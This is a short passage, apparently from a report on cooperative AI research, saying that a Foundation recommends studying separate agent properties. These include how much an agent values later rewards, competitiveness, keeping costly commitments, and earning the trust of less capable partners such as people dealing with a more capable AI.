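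The Foundation recommends instead studying separate properties of agents, such as how much an agent values later rewards, whether it wants to do better than others, whether it keeps commitments that have become costly, and whether it can earn the trust of less capable partners. Two AIs that can inspect each other may not need that last ability, but people dealing with a much more capable AI would need the AI to have it.
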